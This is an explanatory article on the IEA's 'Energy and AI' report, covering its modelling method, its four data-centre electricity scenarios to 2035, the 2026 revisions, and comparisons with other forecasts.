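# The IEA's "Energy and AI" report and its data-centre electricity scenarios to 2035

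## What the report is and the terms needed to read it

*Energy and AI* is a special report that the International Energy Agency (IEA) published in April 2025. The IEA estimates how much electricity the world's data centres use, projects their use over the following decade, and estimates how much energy AI could save in the rest of the economy. Its headline projection is that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, which is more than double their 2024 use and slightly more than Japan's total electricity use today.

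The IEA is an intergovernmental agency in Paris. Industrialised countries founded it in 1974, after the first oil shock, to protect their oil supplies, and governments now rely on it for all kinds of energy statistics and forecasts. It has 32 member countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany, and in February 2026 their ministers invited Colombia to become the 33rd (IEA, 2026). China and India take part as "association countries", without full membership. By the IEA's own count, its members and association countries now use over 80% of the world's energy. Fatih Birol, the executive director since 2015, has widened the agency's work well beyond oil.

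### Why the IEA wrote it, and who took part

The agency published its first special report on digital technology and energy in 2017 and began dedicated work on AI more than a year before *Energy and AI* came out. Birol explained why in the launch announcement, *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*, saying that policy makers and markets had "lacked the tools to fully understand the wide-ranging impacts". In December 2024 the IEA held a conference on AI and energy in Paris for governments, energy companies and technology companies. Two months later, at the AI Action Summit chaired by France and India, it set the report's release for 10 April.

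The first of the report's five chapters introduces AI. Chapter 2 covers how much electricity data centres need, which power plants will supply it, and whether grids can connect the centres in time. Chapter 3 is about using AI to run the energy system, from oilfields and power lines to factories, vehicles and heating. Chapter 4 covers research into new energy technology, such as batteries and cement, and chapter 5 covers energy security, investment, skills, policy and emissions. The main places to check an electricity figure are chapter 2 and the data tables in Annex A. *Energy demand from AI*, a shorter web version of chapter 2, has the main results but not the tables.

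Thomas Spencer and Siddharth Singh were the lead authors, and Laura Cozzi, the IEA's director for sustainability, technology and outlooks, directed the work. Companies with a stake in the subject also contributed. The acknowledgements list Google, Microsoft, Schneider Electric (which sells power and cooling equipment to data centres), Siemens Energy and the power companies Iberdrola and ReNew, but don't specify what each contributed. More than 50 people from outside the IEA reviewed drafts. Some worked for OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and a few for oil companies. Others were researchers who have spent years estimating computing's energy use, such as Jonathan Koomey, Eric Masanet of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Arman Shehabi of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, reviewed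 drafts and also worked with the IEA on its tests of how much electricity an AI query uses. The IEA states that the text reflects the views of its own secretariat, but critics have questioned the industry's role.

For the demand figures, the overlap among the researchers probably matters more. The modelling method comes from Shehabi's laboratory. The IEA checks its estimate of past consumption against other estimates using a review by George Kamiya and Vlad Coroamă. Kamiya also helped analyse and draft the IEA report, and Coroamă reviewed it. Such overlap isn't sinister in a small field, but agreement among people who share data and methods is weaker evidence than agreement among people who work independently.

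### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which equipment draws electricity. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a unit of energy, the amount drawn over some period, and equals one billion kilowatt-hours. Equipment that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh. Announcements of new data centres tend to use gigawatts because the builder has to secure a grid connection of a given size. The IEA's headline figures are in terawatt-hours.

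Converting installed capacity to annual electricity use requires the load factor, which is the average power drawn as a share of that capacity. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres had 97 GW of capacity in 2024. At full capacity all year, they would have used about 850 TWh. Their estimated use was 416 TWh (rounded to 415 in the main text), so the load factor was 49%.

A capacity figure can itself mean several things:

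- Total installed capacity, the 97 GW above, includes cooling and other auxiliary equipment.
- Installed IT capacity, 68 GW in 2024, counts only servers, storage and network equipment.
- Maximum designed capacity is what a building could support when full. It is often higher than the total installed, since operators fill data centres gradually. (A sentence in chapter 2 has this relation the wrong way round; the definitions in Annex B have it right.)

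Multiplying a developer's announced gigawatts by 8.76 overestimates annual consumption in terawatt-hours by a factor of about two at the average load factor, and by more if the building is half empty.

### Data centres and what is in them

A data centre is a building that houses servers, storage and network equipment, with the cooling and power supply they need. It may or may not run AI. On average servers take about 60% of the electricity, storage around 5% and network equipment up to 5%. Most of the rest goes on cooling.

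The IEA sorts data centres by who runs them. Enterprise data centres belong to the business or institution that uses them, such as a bank with its own server rooms. Colocation and service-provider data centres rent space, or space and computers, to many customers. Hyperscale data centres are the very large sites of companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The enterprise share of capacity fell from 85% in 2005 to 28% in 2024. The table gives the IEA's estimates for 2024; small mismatches come from rounding.

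| | Enterprise | Colocation and service provider | Hyperscale | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total installed capacity (GW) | 27 | 35 | 36 | 97 |
| Electricity use (TWh) | 106 | 144 | 166 | 416 |
| Load factor | 45% | 48% | 53% | 49% |
| Power usage effectiveness | 1.92 | 1.53 | 1.14 | 1.41 |

Power usage effectiveness (PUE), in the last row, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its IT equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Enterprise sites typically have a PUE of about 2, so for every kilowatt-hour their IT equipment uses, they use nearly one more for cooling and other overhead. Hyperscale sites get below 1.15. Worldwide, this overhead was about 120 TWh in 2024, more than all the data centres in China used. PUE doesn't measure how much useful work the IT equipment does, so a data centre full of idle servers can still have a low PUE.

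The utilisation rate is the share of servers' computing resources in active use over a period. It averages below 20% in smaller, less efficient enterprise data centres and reaches 50% in well-run hyperscale ones. It differs from the load factor because an idle server still draws power, about 35% of its rated maximum in a modern machine, down from around 60% in 2010. A modern server at 20% utilisation therefore draws roughly half its maximum power.

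An accelerated server is one with graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, which do many calculations in parallel. Most AI work runs on these servers. One with eight such chips can have a rated power above 10 kilowatts, compared with less than 2 kilowatts for one with two. Nobody has good data on how much data-centre electricity goes to AI, so the IEA uses the electricity used by accelerated servers as a proxy. They used 15% of data-centre electricity in 2024, or roughly 60 TWh. This proxy leaves out some AI work that runs on conventional servers and includes some other work, such as scientific computing, that runs on accelerated ones. It still shows that AI used far less electricity in 2024 than data centres as a whole, though a good deal of commentary treats the two amounts as the same.

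### The starting point in 2024

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity. The United States accounted for 45% of that (183 TWh in the IEA's tables), China for 25% (102 TWh) and Europe for 15% (68 TWh).

These amounts are still a modest share of each region's electricity use: a little over 4% in the United States, just under 2% in Europe and 1.1% in China. But data centres cluster, so their share is much higher in some places. They use around 20% of Ireland's metered electricity and 25% of Virginia's, and more than 10% in five other US states. This is why the IEA can say that data centres are a small part of world demand and also that some local grids are in difficulty.

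The 415 TWh is an estimate, because very few governments require operators to report how much electricity their data centres use, and most of the large companies don't publish it separately. The IEA calculates it from the number of servers sold and assumptions about how they run. Other estimates for past years differ widely, and the IEA concedes that its figure for China, a quarter of the total, rests on data with substantial gaps. Any error in the estimate carries over into projections to 2030.

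### How consumption got there

Data-centre electricity consumption in the United States almost doubled between 2000 and 2005 as the internet spread, and people began to worry about runaway growth. But from 2005 to 2015 world consumption grew by only about 3% a year, while internet traffic, mobile broadband subscriptions and social media accounts each grew by more than 25% a year. Efficiency gains accounted for the difference. Companies moved their computing from their own server rooms into larger, better-run data centres, and servers did more work per kilowatt-hour and wasted less electricity when idle.

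Growth in data-centre electricity use picked up sharply from around 2017 and averaged 10% a year from 2015 to 2024. The stock of servers began growing twice as fast, and several of the efficiency gains slowed. The IEA names cloud computing, online video, social media and AI as causes. Most of the growth up to 2024 came from ordinary computing rather than AI. Data centres added around 250 TWh in the decade to 2024, while accelerated servers used only about 60 TWh in 2024, or perhaps 90 TWh with their share of the cooling. For comparison, air conditioning and other space cooling added about 700 TWh over the same decade.

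The lull is a precedent for efficiency gains offsetting a boom in demand. But much of it came from moving work out of enterprise data centres, and their share of capacity has already fallen to 28%, so that can't happen again on the same scale.

### The four cases, and why 2030 differs from 2035

The IEA does not offer a single forecast. It has four cases, and they run from about 700 to 1,720 TWh in 2035. The Base Case is the central one, in which regulation stays as it is and server sales follow the industry's own forecasts. In the Lift-Off Case people and firms take up AI faster, and shortages of chips and grid connections hold construction back less. The High Efficiency Case has the same demand for digital services as the Base Case, but better software, hardware and buildings meet it with less electricity. In the Headwinds Case AI spreads more slowly, companies struggle to make money from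 it and cut their investment, and bottlenecks delay new sites. (A fifth case, the Widespread Adoption Case, answers a different question, namely how much energy and emissions known uses of AI could save in industry, transport and buildings.)

The IEA calls its results to 2030 projections and those for 2035 exploratory, because lists of planned data centres extend only a few years ahead and industry forecasts of chip and server production cover three to five years. The main set of forecasts behind the Base Case stops at 2028, so even the 2030 figure depends on the IEA's assumption that the trend continues for two more years. No such lists or forecasts reach 2035, and the data tables mark every figure for that year with a warning.

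The IEA publishes figures for 2035 despite the uncertainty because utilities and grid operators have to commit money before anyone knows how much electricity AI will need. A company can have a data centre running in two to three years, but a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and a gas-fired power plant ordered in 2025 might not start up until after 2030.

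## How the electricity demand in the four cases is calculated

All four cases start from the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year. The IEA uses that number to work out how many servers are in use, how much power they draw, and how much more electricity their buildings need for cooling and other overhead. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in California, developed this method over the past two decades. The IEA adopted it, along with many of the laboratory's figures for American servers.

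Server shipments are a sounder basis for a projection than internet traffic or announced projects, though those would be easier to use, because shipments count equipment that has been built and paid for. Data-centre consumption barely followed the growth of internet traffic between 2005 and 2015, and many of the projects that developers have announced will never be built. In January 2026 the queue of large customers waiting to connect to the Texas grid, most of them data centres, came to over 230 GW, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the follow-up report of April 2026. The highest demand ever recorded in Texas is 85 GW.

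### From shipments to terawatt-hours

The shipment figures come from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research company. They combine past shipments and forecasts for 2019 to 2028, and the IEA extends the trend beyond that. The IEA also compares the IDC figures with data from two other research firms, Omdia and SemiAnalysis, and from the Borderstep Institute in Germany.

The report then estimates the number of servers in use from yearly shipments and how long owners keep each server. For example, if manufacturers shipped 10 million servers a year, 50 million would be in use if each lasted five years, and 60 million if each lasted six. In the Base Case, the stock of servers grows by more than 60% by 2030, and longer lifetimes account for around a third of that growth.

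The average server also gets more powerful, because a growing share of servers are accelerated servers with eight AI chips each. Accelerated servers still make up less than 10% of the stock in 2030, but their total capacity grows almost fivefold, compared with 1.8-fold for conventional servers.

A server rarely runs flat out, so the IEA uses this formula for the power it draws on average:

average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation rate + idle power

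For example, a server might have a maximum power of 10 kW and draw 35% of that when idle. At a utilisation rate of 50%, its average power would be (10 − 3.5) × 0.5 + 3.5 = 6.75 kW. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, it would use about 59 megawatt-hours (MWh), excluding cooling. Maximum power here means the most the server draws in operation, which is generally less than its rated power, especially for accelerated servers.

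At 20% utilisation, the same server averages 4.8 kW. It does 40% as much work as at 50% utilisation but uses 71% as much electricity, which is why moving work out of underused company server rooms saved so much electricity between 2005 and 2015.

The IEA models storage and network equipment more simply. It estimates the number of storage drives from hard-disk shipments and keeps their utilisation constant. It estimates network equipment from the number of ports per server and assumes that it always runs at full utilisation. The exception is the very fast networking that links AI chips, which depends only on the number of accelerated servers.

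The IEA then divides the equipment among regions, mainly according to IDC's regional breakdown. For finer detail it also uses data on market revenues and a World Bank index of digital adoption that dates from 2016. Within each region it takes the three types of data centre separately:

electricity use = sum over the three types of (servers + storage + network) × PUE

The PUE depends on the type of data centre and the local climate. The 59 MWh server above needs about 67 MWh in a hyperscale data centre, where the average PUE is 1.14, and about 114 MWh in an enterprise data centre, where the average is 1.92.

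### Reproducing the totals

Annex A gives enough detail to check the 2024 total. IT equipment used 146 TWh that year in hyperscale data centres, 94 TWh in colocation and service-provider data centres, and 55 TWh in enterprise data centres. Multiplying these figures by their respective PUEs of 1.14, 1.53 and 1.92 and adding the results gives 416 TWh, the published total.

Multiplying installed capacity by the hours in a year and the load factor is a quicker way to check the totals. For 2024, 97 GW at a load factor of 49% gives the published total. For 2030, 226 GW × 8,760 hours × 48% gives about 950 TWh, which differs from the published 946 TWh only because the load factor is rounded. The load factor is an output of the model, so these matches show only that the tables are consistent. They also give a useful conversion from capacity to demand, since each gigawatt of total installed capacity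 in the IEA's figures uses a little over 4 TWh a year.

Accelerated servers account for almost half of the Base Case's growth in electricity demand to 2030, and conventional servers for around 20%. The rest comes from storage, networks, cooling and other overhead. Electricity use grows by 30% a year for accelerated servers and 9% for conventional servers. The average PUE improves from 1.41 to 1.29, which saves around 90 TWh.

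After 2030, growth in the Base Case drops from about 15% a year to about 5%, partly because PUE falls further, to 1.21. The rest of the drop is probably because, in a stock model, retirements catch up with yearly shipments once shipments stop rising quickly, and the stock levels off. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on assumptions about shipments in years that no industry forecast covers.

### How the four cases differ

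| Case | Main assumptions | Capacity in 2030 (GW) | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Use in 2035 (TWh) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Current regulation; server shipments follow industry forecasts to 2028 and the same trend afterwards; efficiency keeps improving | 226 | 946 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption; no shortage of advanced chips; developers choose sites with spare power and generate more of their own | 305 | 1,264 | 1,719 |
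| High Efficiency | Same demand for digital services as the Base Case; leaner software and AI models, more specialised chips, a shift out of enterprise data centres | 185 | 792 | 972 |
| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption; weak revenue from AI cuts investment; grid and supply-chain delays | 158 | 669 | 707 |

The load factor stays between 47% and 50% in all four cases. The average PUE is also nearly the same in the Base, Lift-Off and Headwinds Cases, so electricity demand in those three differs almost entirely because of the amount of equipment installed. Annex A gives the capacity in each case, but not the shipments behind it or a formula for converting "stronger AI adoption" into a number of servers. Readers therefore can't check whether 305 GW is the right capacity for an AI boom, though they can confirm that it leads to 1,264 TWh.

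In the Lift-Off Case, the extra growth depends on builders avoiding grid constraints. The IEA reasons that training and several uses of AI don't need to be close to customers, so companies can build wherever there is land and power. They also rely more on on-site generators, including gas-fired ones, and keep the grid as a backup. By 2035, data centres use 4.4% of the world's electricity. Enterprise capacity nearly triples by 2030, from 27 to 78 GW, which is odd because AI growth so far has favoured the very large operators.

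Even in the Headwinds Case, data centres use about 60% more electricity in 2030 than in 2024. Their consumption then levels off, as efficiency gains offset most of the remaining growth in computing. None of the four cases includes a crash in which companies cancel orders and leave existing servers idle.

### Where the High Efficiency saving comes from

Data centres use 154 TWh less in 2030 in the High Efficiency Case than in the Base Case. Roughly two-thirds of the saving, about 98 TWh at the Base Case's PUE, comes from IT equipment using 657 TWh instead of 733. The other third comes from a lower average PUE, 1.21 instead of 1.29.

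The average PUE is lower than in the Base Case mostly because enterprise data centres, the least efficient type, almost disappear. Their capacity drops from 27 GW in 2024 to 3 GW in 2030, while in the Base Case it doubles to 55 GW. Better cooling contributes little, because the PUE of each type of data centre is similar in both cases. Hyperscale data centres have a PUE of 1.10 in both, colocation and service-provider sites have 1.32 instead of 1.33, and enterprise sites have 1.67 instead of 1.71.

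For that to happen, businesses would have to shut nearly nine-tenths of their own server capacity in six years. This seems very unlikely, because banks, hospitals and government departments often keep servers on site for legal or security reasons. It is also hard to reconcile with the IEA's description, in the same chapter, of the shift away from enterprise data centres as "mostly tapped". In the 2026 follow-up, the IEA put enterprise capacity in this case at 27 GW in 2030, and the total rose from 792 to 868 TWh.

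The saving in IT electricity, about 10% by 2030, is easier to believe, so this part of the case is better evidence of what efficiency can do. The saving comes from better code, smaller AI models for simple tasks and chips designed for particular jobs.

### How solid the inputs are

The model's results can only be as accurate as its estimate of past consumption. *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025), which the IEA gave to the Environmental Law Institute two months before the report came out, describes the historical data as "quite patchy and uncertain". The IEA says, however, that careful comparison of several sources leads to broadly similar totals, and cites the review *Data Centre Energy Use* (2025) by Kamiya and Coroamă, who also contributed to the report.

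Company reports provide some evidence from outside the model. The IEA later calculated that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together used about 110 TWh in 2024, roughly a quarter of the world's data-centre total. Part of that figure is an estimate, because the IEA had to infer Amazon's electricity use from its water figures. The estimate for the other three-quarters depends much more on the model.

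The method is American in origin, and the IEA applies US estimates of server lifetime, power draw and utilisation to the whole world. Its PUE estimates vary with climate and type of data centre, which is its main allowance for regional differences, but they draw on a study of American data centres by Lei and Masanet. The IEA used data from Google, one of the most efficient operators in the world, to estimate how PUE improves over time. These choices do little harm to the US figure, but they could distort the figures for the rest of the world.

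China matters most here, because it accounts for a third of the Base Case's growth to 2030 and the IEA's data on it have large gaps. If Chinese data centres had a load factor of 40% in 2030 instead of the 48% in the tables, because operators had built ahead of demand, the same 67 GW of capacity would use about 47 TWh less. This would lower the world total by 5%, a noticeable error but a small one compared with the differences between the cases.

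IDC sells the shipment data, so outsiders can't rerun the model without paying. The IEA's defence is that it compares IDC's figures with several other sources and publishes its formulas and results. That is a reasonable answer for past shipments, which several firms track, but a weaker one for forecasts, because analysts at all these firms follow the same manufacturers and may share the same optimism or blind spots.

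The IEA also attaches no probabilities to its cases, so it would be wrong to treat the range as a confidence interval or its midpoint as a best guess. It describes the results for 2035 as "exploratory scenarios to inform technology and policy choices", a purpose that doesn't strictly require probabilities. A grid operator can check whether a plan would work at both 700 and 1,720 TWh without knowing how likely either is. All four cases start from the same 2024 estimate and use the same US server data. If real consumption in 2024 was 15% higher than the IEA estimates, all four are probably too low by a similar proportion, and the spread between them does not reflect this error.

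### How much of it is AI

The 945 TWh projected for 2030 covers everything that data centres do, including email, video streaming and bank records. The IEA uses accelerated servers as a proxy for AI. At the Base Case growth rate of 30% a year, their consumption would rise from 15% of the total in 2024 to about a third in 2030, or about 300 TWh. This figure covers only the servers, not their cooling.

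The IEA's 2026 follow-up gives a higher figure, 465 TWh in 2030, for "AI-focused data centres". This figure is broader because it covers whole facilities with large numbers of accelerated servers, but it is still only about half of what all data centres use that year.

Neither figure measures AI directly. The proxy overcounts AI's electricity use in some ways and undercounts it in others, and there is no good data on which error is larger. Some AI work may also move to phones and laptops, where data-centre totals would not include it.

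Alex de Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the journal *Joule*, approached the question from the chip factories. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through one packaging process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which joins each processor to its memory. Demand exceeded TSMC's packaging capacity in 2023 and 2024, so the capacity sets a limit on how many AI chips anyone could have made. The estimate then goes as follows:

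1. Analysts put TSMC's packaging capacity at about 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024, and estimate that Nvidia and AMD used a little over half of it.
2. The size of each chip package determines how many fit on a wafer. A wafer yields 29 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, for example, so Nvidia could have made about 3.3 million of them in 2024.
3. Multiplying the number of chips by their rated power (700 watts for a Hopper) gives 3.8 GW for Nvidia and AMD. Scaling up to all of TSMC's capacity gives 6.7 GW.
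4. The rest of each AI server adds at least 79%, which brings the range to 6.8–12 GW.
5. With a utilisation rate of 65% and a PUE of 1.2, average demand is 5.3–9.4 GW, or 46–82 TWh over a year.

De Vries-Gao compared this with the IEA's 415 TWh for all data centres and got an AI share of 11–20%. The IEA's 15% falls inside that range, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. De Vries-Gao included cooling, which the 15% leaves out. Adding it at the same PUE of 1.2 would raise the IEA's share to about 18%. He also based his estimate for 2025 only on chips made in 2023 and 2024, leaving out older and newer ones. He multiplied rated power by utilisation, with no separate allowance for idle power.

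The agreement is still some evidence for both estimates, because one starts from servers sold and the other from chips packaged. It would be stronger evidence if de Vries-Gao had not divided by the IEA's own total.

AI's share was also rising quickly. TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity again in 2025, and de Vries-Gao calculated that AI systems could be drawing 23 GW by the end of that year, close to half the average power of all data centres in 2024. Total consumption over 2025 would be much lower than this year-end rate implies.

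Later estimates are similar. VU Amsterdam's *AI’s hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025), the university's announcement of a second study by de Vries-Gao, puts AI's share of data-centre electricity in 2024 at 15–20%. WABE's *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* reports about 20%, from a United Nations University study.

Better estimates would need data from the companies. De Vries-Gao (2025) points out in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* that operators' environmental reports don't separate AI from other work. Google is the only large technology company that has ever done so. Its researchers reported that machine learning accounted for 10–15% of the company's total energy use from 2019 to 2021. Google has since stopped publishing the figure and has called the distinction "not meaningful".

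## Checking the projections and using them in debates on AI growth and policy

The IEA's April 2026 follow-up gives the first chance to compare the projections with later data. The IEA now estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, about 17% more than in 2024. Electricity use overall grew by 3%, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, its statement announcing the follow-up. The United States accounted for 41 TWh of the increase in data-centre use, China for 15 and Europe for 4. The central projection for 2030 has barely changed and is now 945 TWh in the tables, which the text rounds to 950.

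The IEA correctly describes the growth in 2025 as in line with its projections, but this is only weak evidence that the original projection was right. One year can't show which case the world is following. If consumption grew at a constant rate from 2024 to each case's 2030 figure, it would have reached about 477 TWh in 2025 in the Base Case, 501 TWh in the Lift-Off Case and 450 TWh in the Headwinds Case. The IEA's estimate of 485 TWh is closest to the Base Case, but an error of little more than 3% would put it on the Lift-Off path, and nobody knows the world total to within 3%. The IEA also calculated this estimate with its own model, before the largest companies had published their 2025 consumption.

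### What the IEA changed in 2026

The Base Case did not change, but the other three cases moved much closer to it. The table shows electricity use in TWh.

| Case | 2030, first edition | 2030, follow-up | 2035, first edition | 2035, follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 946 | 945 | 1,193 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | 1,264 | 1,008 | 1,719 | 1,637 |
| High Efficiency | 792 | 868 | 972 | 1,013 |
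| Headwinds | 669 | 833 | 707 | 942 |

The gap between the highest and lowest cases in 2030 shrank from 595 TWh to 175 TWh. The IEA explains that shortages of equipment and grid connections make very fast growth less likely before 2030, while heavy investment and energy-intensive uses such as AI agents make a slowdown less likely to start soon.

The new range looks too narrow on both sides. If consumption kept growing at 17% a year, it would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030, more than in the revised Lift-Off Case. The Headwinds Case is now only 12% below the Base Case, a small drop for a scenario in which the industry cuts investment. A deeper slump should be taken seriously because, according to the follow-up, the Base Case needs $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres from 2026 to 2030, more than the companies can fund themselves, and stock-market investors became more cautious in late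 2025. A utility that wants to know how its plans would fare in a bad year for AI would do better to test them against the original Headwinds figure of 669 TWh.

The follow-up is also inconsistent about 2035. Its text gives a range of 700 to 1,700 TWh and describes the Headwinds Case as largely unchanged, but the lowest figure in its tables is 942 TWh. The range in the text seems to be left over from the 2025 report. The IEA also suggests that growth after 2030 could be even faster than in Lift-Off, its high case, once today's shortages ease. It gives no figure for this, and the Lift-Off figure for 2035 in the tables is lower than before.

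The IEA's latest main annual report, the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 in the Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026). That is at most about 6% above the earlier figure of 945 TWh, and some of the difference may be rounding. The scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they aren't yet in force, but it doesn't assume that governments will keep every pledge, according to Evans's *IEA* (2026), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief.

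### The IEA's earlier forecast for 2026

The IEA published *Electricity 2024* in January 2024, before it had built the model behind *Energy and AI*. The report forecast that data centres would use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026, with a central estimate of just over 800 TWh. These figures included cryptocurrency mining, which *Energy and AI* leaves out. News coverage often quoted the top of the range, saying that data centres could use more than 1,000 TWh by 2026.

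*Electricity 2024* projected that cryptocurrency would use about 160 TWh in 2026. Subtracting that leaves a central estimate of about 640 TWh for data centres, with a range of roughly 460 to 890 TWh. The follow-up's Base Case implies about 555 TWh in 2026 if growth is steady from 2025. On this comparison, the earlier central estimate was about 15% too high after four years, and the headline figure of 1,000 TWh was far too high.

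This is a fair record for a young and poorly measured industry. It gives some idea of how large an error to expect in the 2030 figure, but one forecast isn't enough to tell whether the IEA tends to forecast too high or too low.

### How other forecasts compare

Most well-known forecasts have a different scope from the IEA's, such as one country or only AI, and many are in gigawatts. The differences are smaller after conversion, though some remain.

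The closest comparison is with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose method the IEA adopted. The laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* projected that American data centres would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. The IEA's central path for the United States rises from 224 TWh in 2025 to 426 in 2030, which implies about 330 TWh in 2028, near the bottom of the laboratory's range and more than 200 TWh below the top. Part of the gap comes from different starting estimates, since the laboratory put American consumption in 2023 at 176 TWh and the IEA put it at 154. The rest comes mostly from assumptions about how many AI servers companies will buy and how hard they will run them.

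Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND reached a much higher figure in *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025). They calculated that AI data centres alone would need 327 GW worldwide by 2030 if the supply of AI chips kept growing exponentially. At the IEA's average load factor of 48%, these data centres would use about 1,375 TWh a year, more than all data centres use in the original Lift-Off Case. AI servers may run closer to full capacity than average, which would raise the figure.

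RAND's figure of 327 GW by 2030 shows what a trend would require, but does not account for whether factories and grids could deliver it. The IEA cites analysts who think production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. Five years at that rate would add 125 GW, so manufacturers would have to expand production massively in 2028 and 2029 to reach RAND's figure.

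*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI and the American electricity research institute EPRI, estimated that AI in the United States had about 5 GW of power capacity and could need more than 50 GW by 2030. The IEA's projection for 2030 implies a similar capacity. In its follow-up, the IEA projects that AI-focused data centres worldwide will use 465 TWh in 2030, an average load of 53 GW. At a load factor of 48%, they would need about 110 GW of capacity, and the American share would be about 50 GW if it matched the country's share of all data-centre electricity. The same conversion gives about 17 GW for the United States in 2025, more than three times Epoch AI and EPRI's starting figure. They probably define AI capacity more narrowly, so the agreement for 2030 may be partly coincidental.

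### Is the Base Case too low or too high?

The best argument that the Base Case is too low is technology companies' spending. The largest cloud companies and their newer rivals have announced $715 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, 75% more than the year before, most of it for data centres. The IEA's projection requires $3.9 trillion over five years, an average of $780 billion a year, so these companies' planned spending for 2026 is more than nine-tenths of that average. If their spending grew by 20% a year after that, it would total about $5.3 trillion by 2030, excluding most of the spending in China and by smaller operators.

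But a dollar now buys less computing, so some of the extra money will go towards higher prices rather than more servers. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its computers.

Announced projects also suggest that capacity could exceed the projections, most clearly in regions that have few data centres today. Developers have proposed almost 10 GW in the Middle East, while the Base Case has 0.7 GW there in 2030. One large site would make that figure obsolete. The IEA acknowledges that a single delay or cancellation could change the outlook for such a region, so its figures for small markets are of little use for planning.

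The argument that the Base Case is too high starts with doubts about those same announcements. American utilities have received requests that exceed their peak demand or their entire generating capacity, and Business Recorder reported concern that technology companies were approaching several utilities about the same project. Laura Cozzi, who directed *Energy and AI*, said the agency wanted to help make sense of the "real queue". The Texas queue grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's article *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. By comparison, the Base Case has 27 GW of data-centre capacity in all of Europe in 2030.

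The objection that some grid applications are speculative applies much less to the IEA's projection than to forecasts that add up those applications. Speculative applications could still affect the projection indirectly if chip makers and market analysts mistake inflated plans for firm demand.

There are other reasons to expect less growth. The IEA cites Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition and counted 20 American projects worth $98 billion that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. China has cancelled many projects, and its senior officials have warned against building too much. Investors could also lose patience before AI revenue catches up with spending.

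On balance, the evidence so far suggests that consumption in 2030 will be somewhat above 945 TWh. Reaching 945 TWh would take growth of only about 14% a year from 2025, which is slower than growth in 2025, and spending is still rising. Consumption could be much higher only if the memory shortage ended soon and grid connections got faster. It would probably take a financial shock, which nobody can forecast from server shipments, to make consumption much lower.

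### Will electricity limit the growth of AI?

Both sides of this argument can find support in the IEA's figures. In the Base Case, data centres have 226 GW of installed capacity in 2030 but an average load of only about 108 GW. The world as a whole can generate enough electricity for this. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects world electricity use to grow from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030. Data centres would account for 460 TWh of that increase, or less than a tenth.

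The difficulty is getting power to a particular site by a particular date. The IEA estimates that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data-centre capacity planned for construction by 2030. It based this estimate on where companies plan to build, how congested the local grids are, and how long connections take there. It also tested different assumptions about how many sites would have to wait.

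The Base Case adds 129 GW between 2024 and 2030, so the 20% estimated to be at risk of delay is about 26 GW. If none of that capacity started up before 2031, consumption in 2030 would be about 110 TWh lower, or roughly 835 TWh, which is almost exactly the figure in the follow-up's Headwinds Case. This is an extreme reading, because capacity at risk of delay may still open on time, and many delayed sites would open before the end of 2030. However, the estimate dates from 2025, and the IEA says bottlenecks have tightened since then.

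In many places, a data centre can wait five to ten years for a grid connection, around five years for a gas turbine, and two to three years for a transformer. NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA* notes that waits for transformers and cables doubled in three years. A new chip factory takes about two years, and the memory shortage could last until at least late 2027. This suggests that chips will limit worldwide growth more until about 2028, and that grids and power equipment could matter more afterwards. Developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, and regulators are trying to shorten it by asking for larger deposits or by connecting whichever projects are ready first. Some grid operators also offer earlier connections to customers who agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power.

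AI could become more capable even under a firm limit on electricity. The IEA cites research that found the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. If that continued for five years, the same performance would need about 1/180 as much computing. But companies have mostly used such gains to do more. Reasoning, video generation and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer.

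Training the largest models could be a harder case, because Epoch AI and EPRI estimated that a single frontier training run could need 4 to 16 GW by 2030. That is a small part of the Base Case's 226 GW, but very few places could supply that much power to one site, so companies may have to spread a run over several sites. The IEA's global total can't be used to judge whether they will manage this.

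### How the projections reach policy

The IEA includes its data-centre projections in the long-term scenarios of the *World Energy Outlook*, so governments that plan with those scenarios use the projections even if they don't cite *Energy and AI*. The agency has also announced a regular forum on energy and AI for governments and companies.

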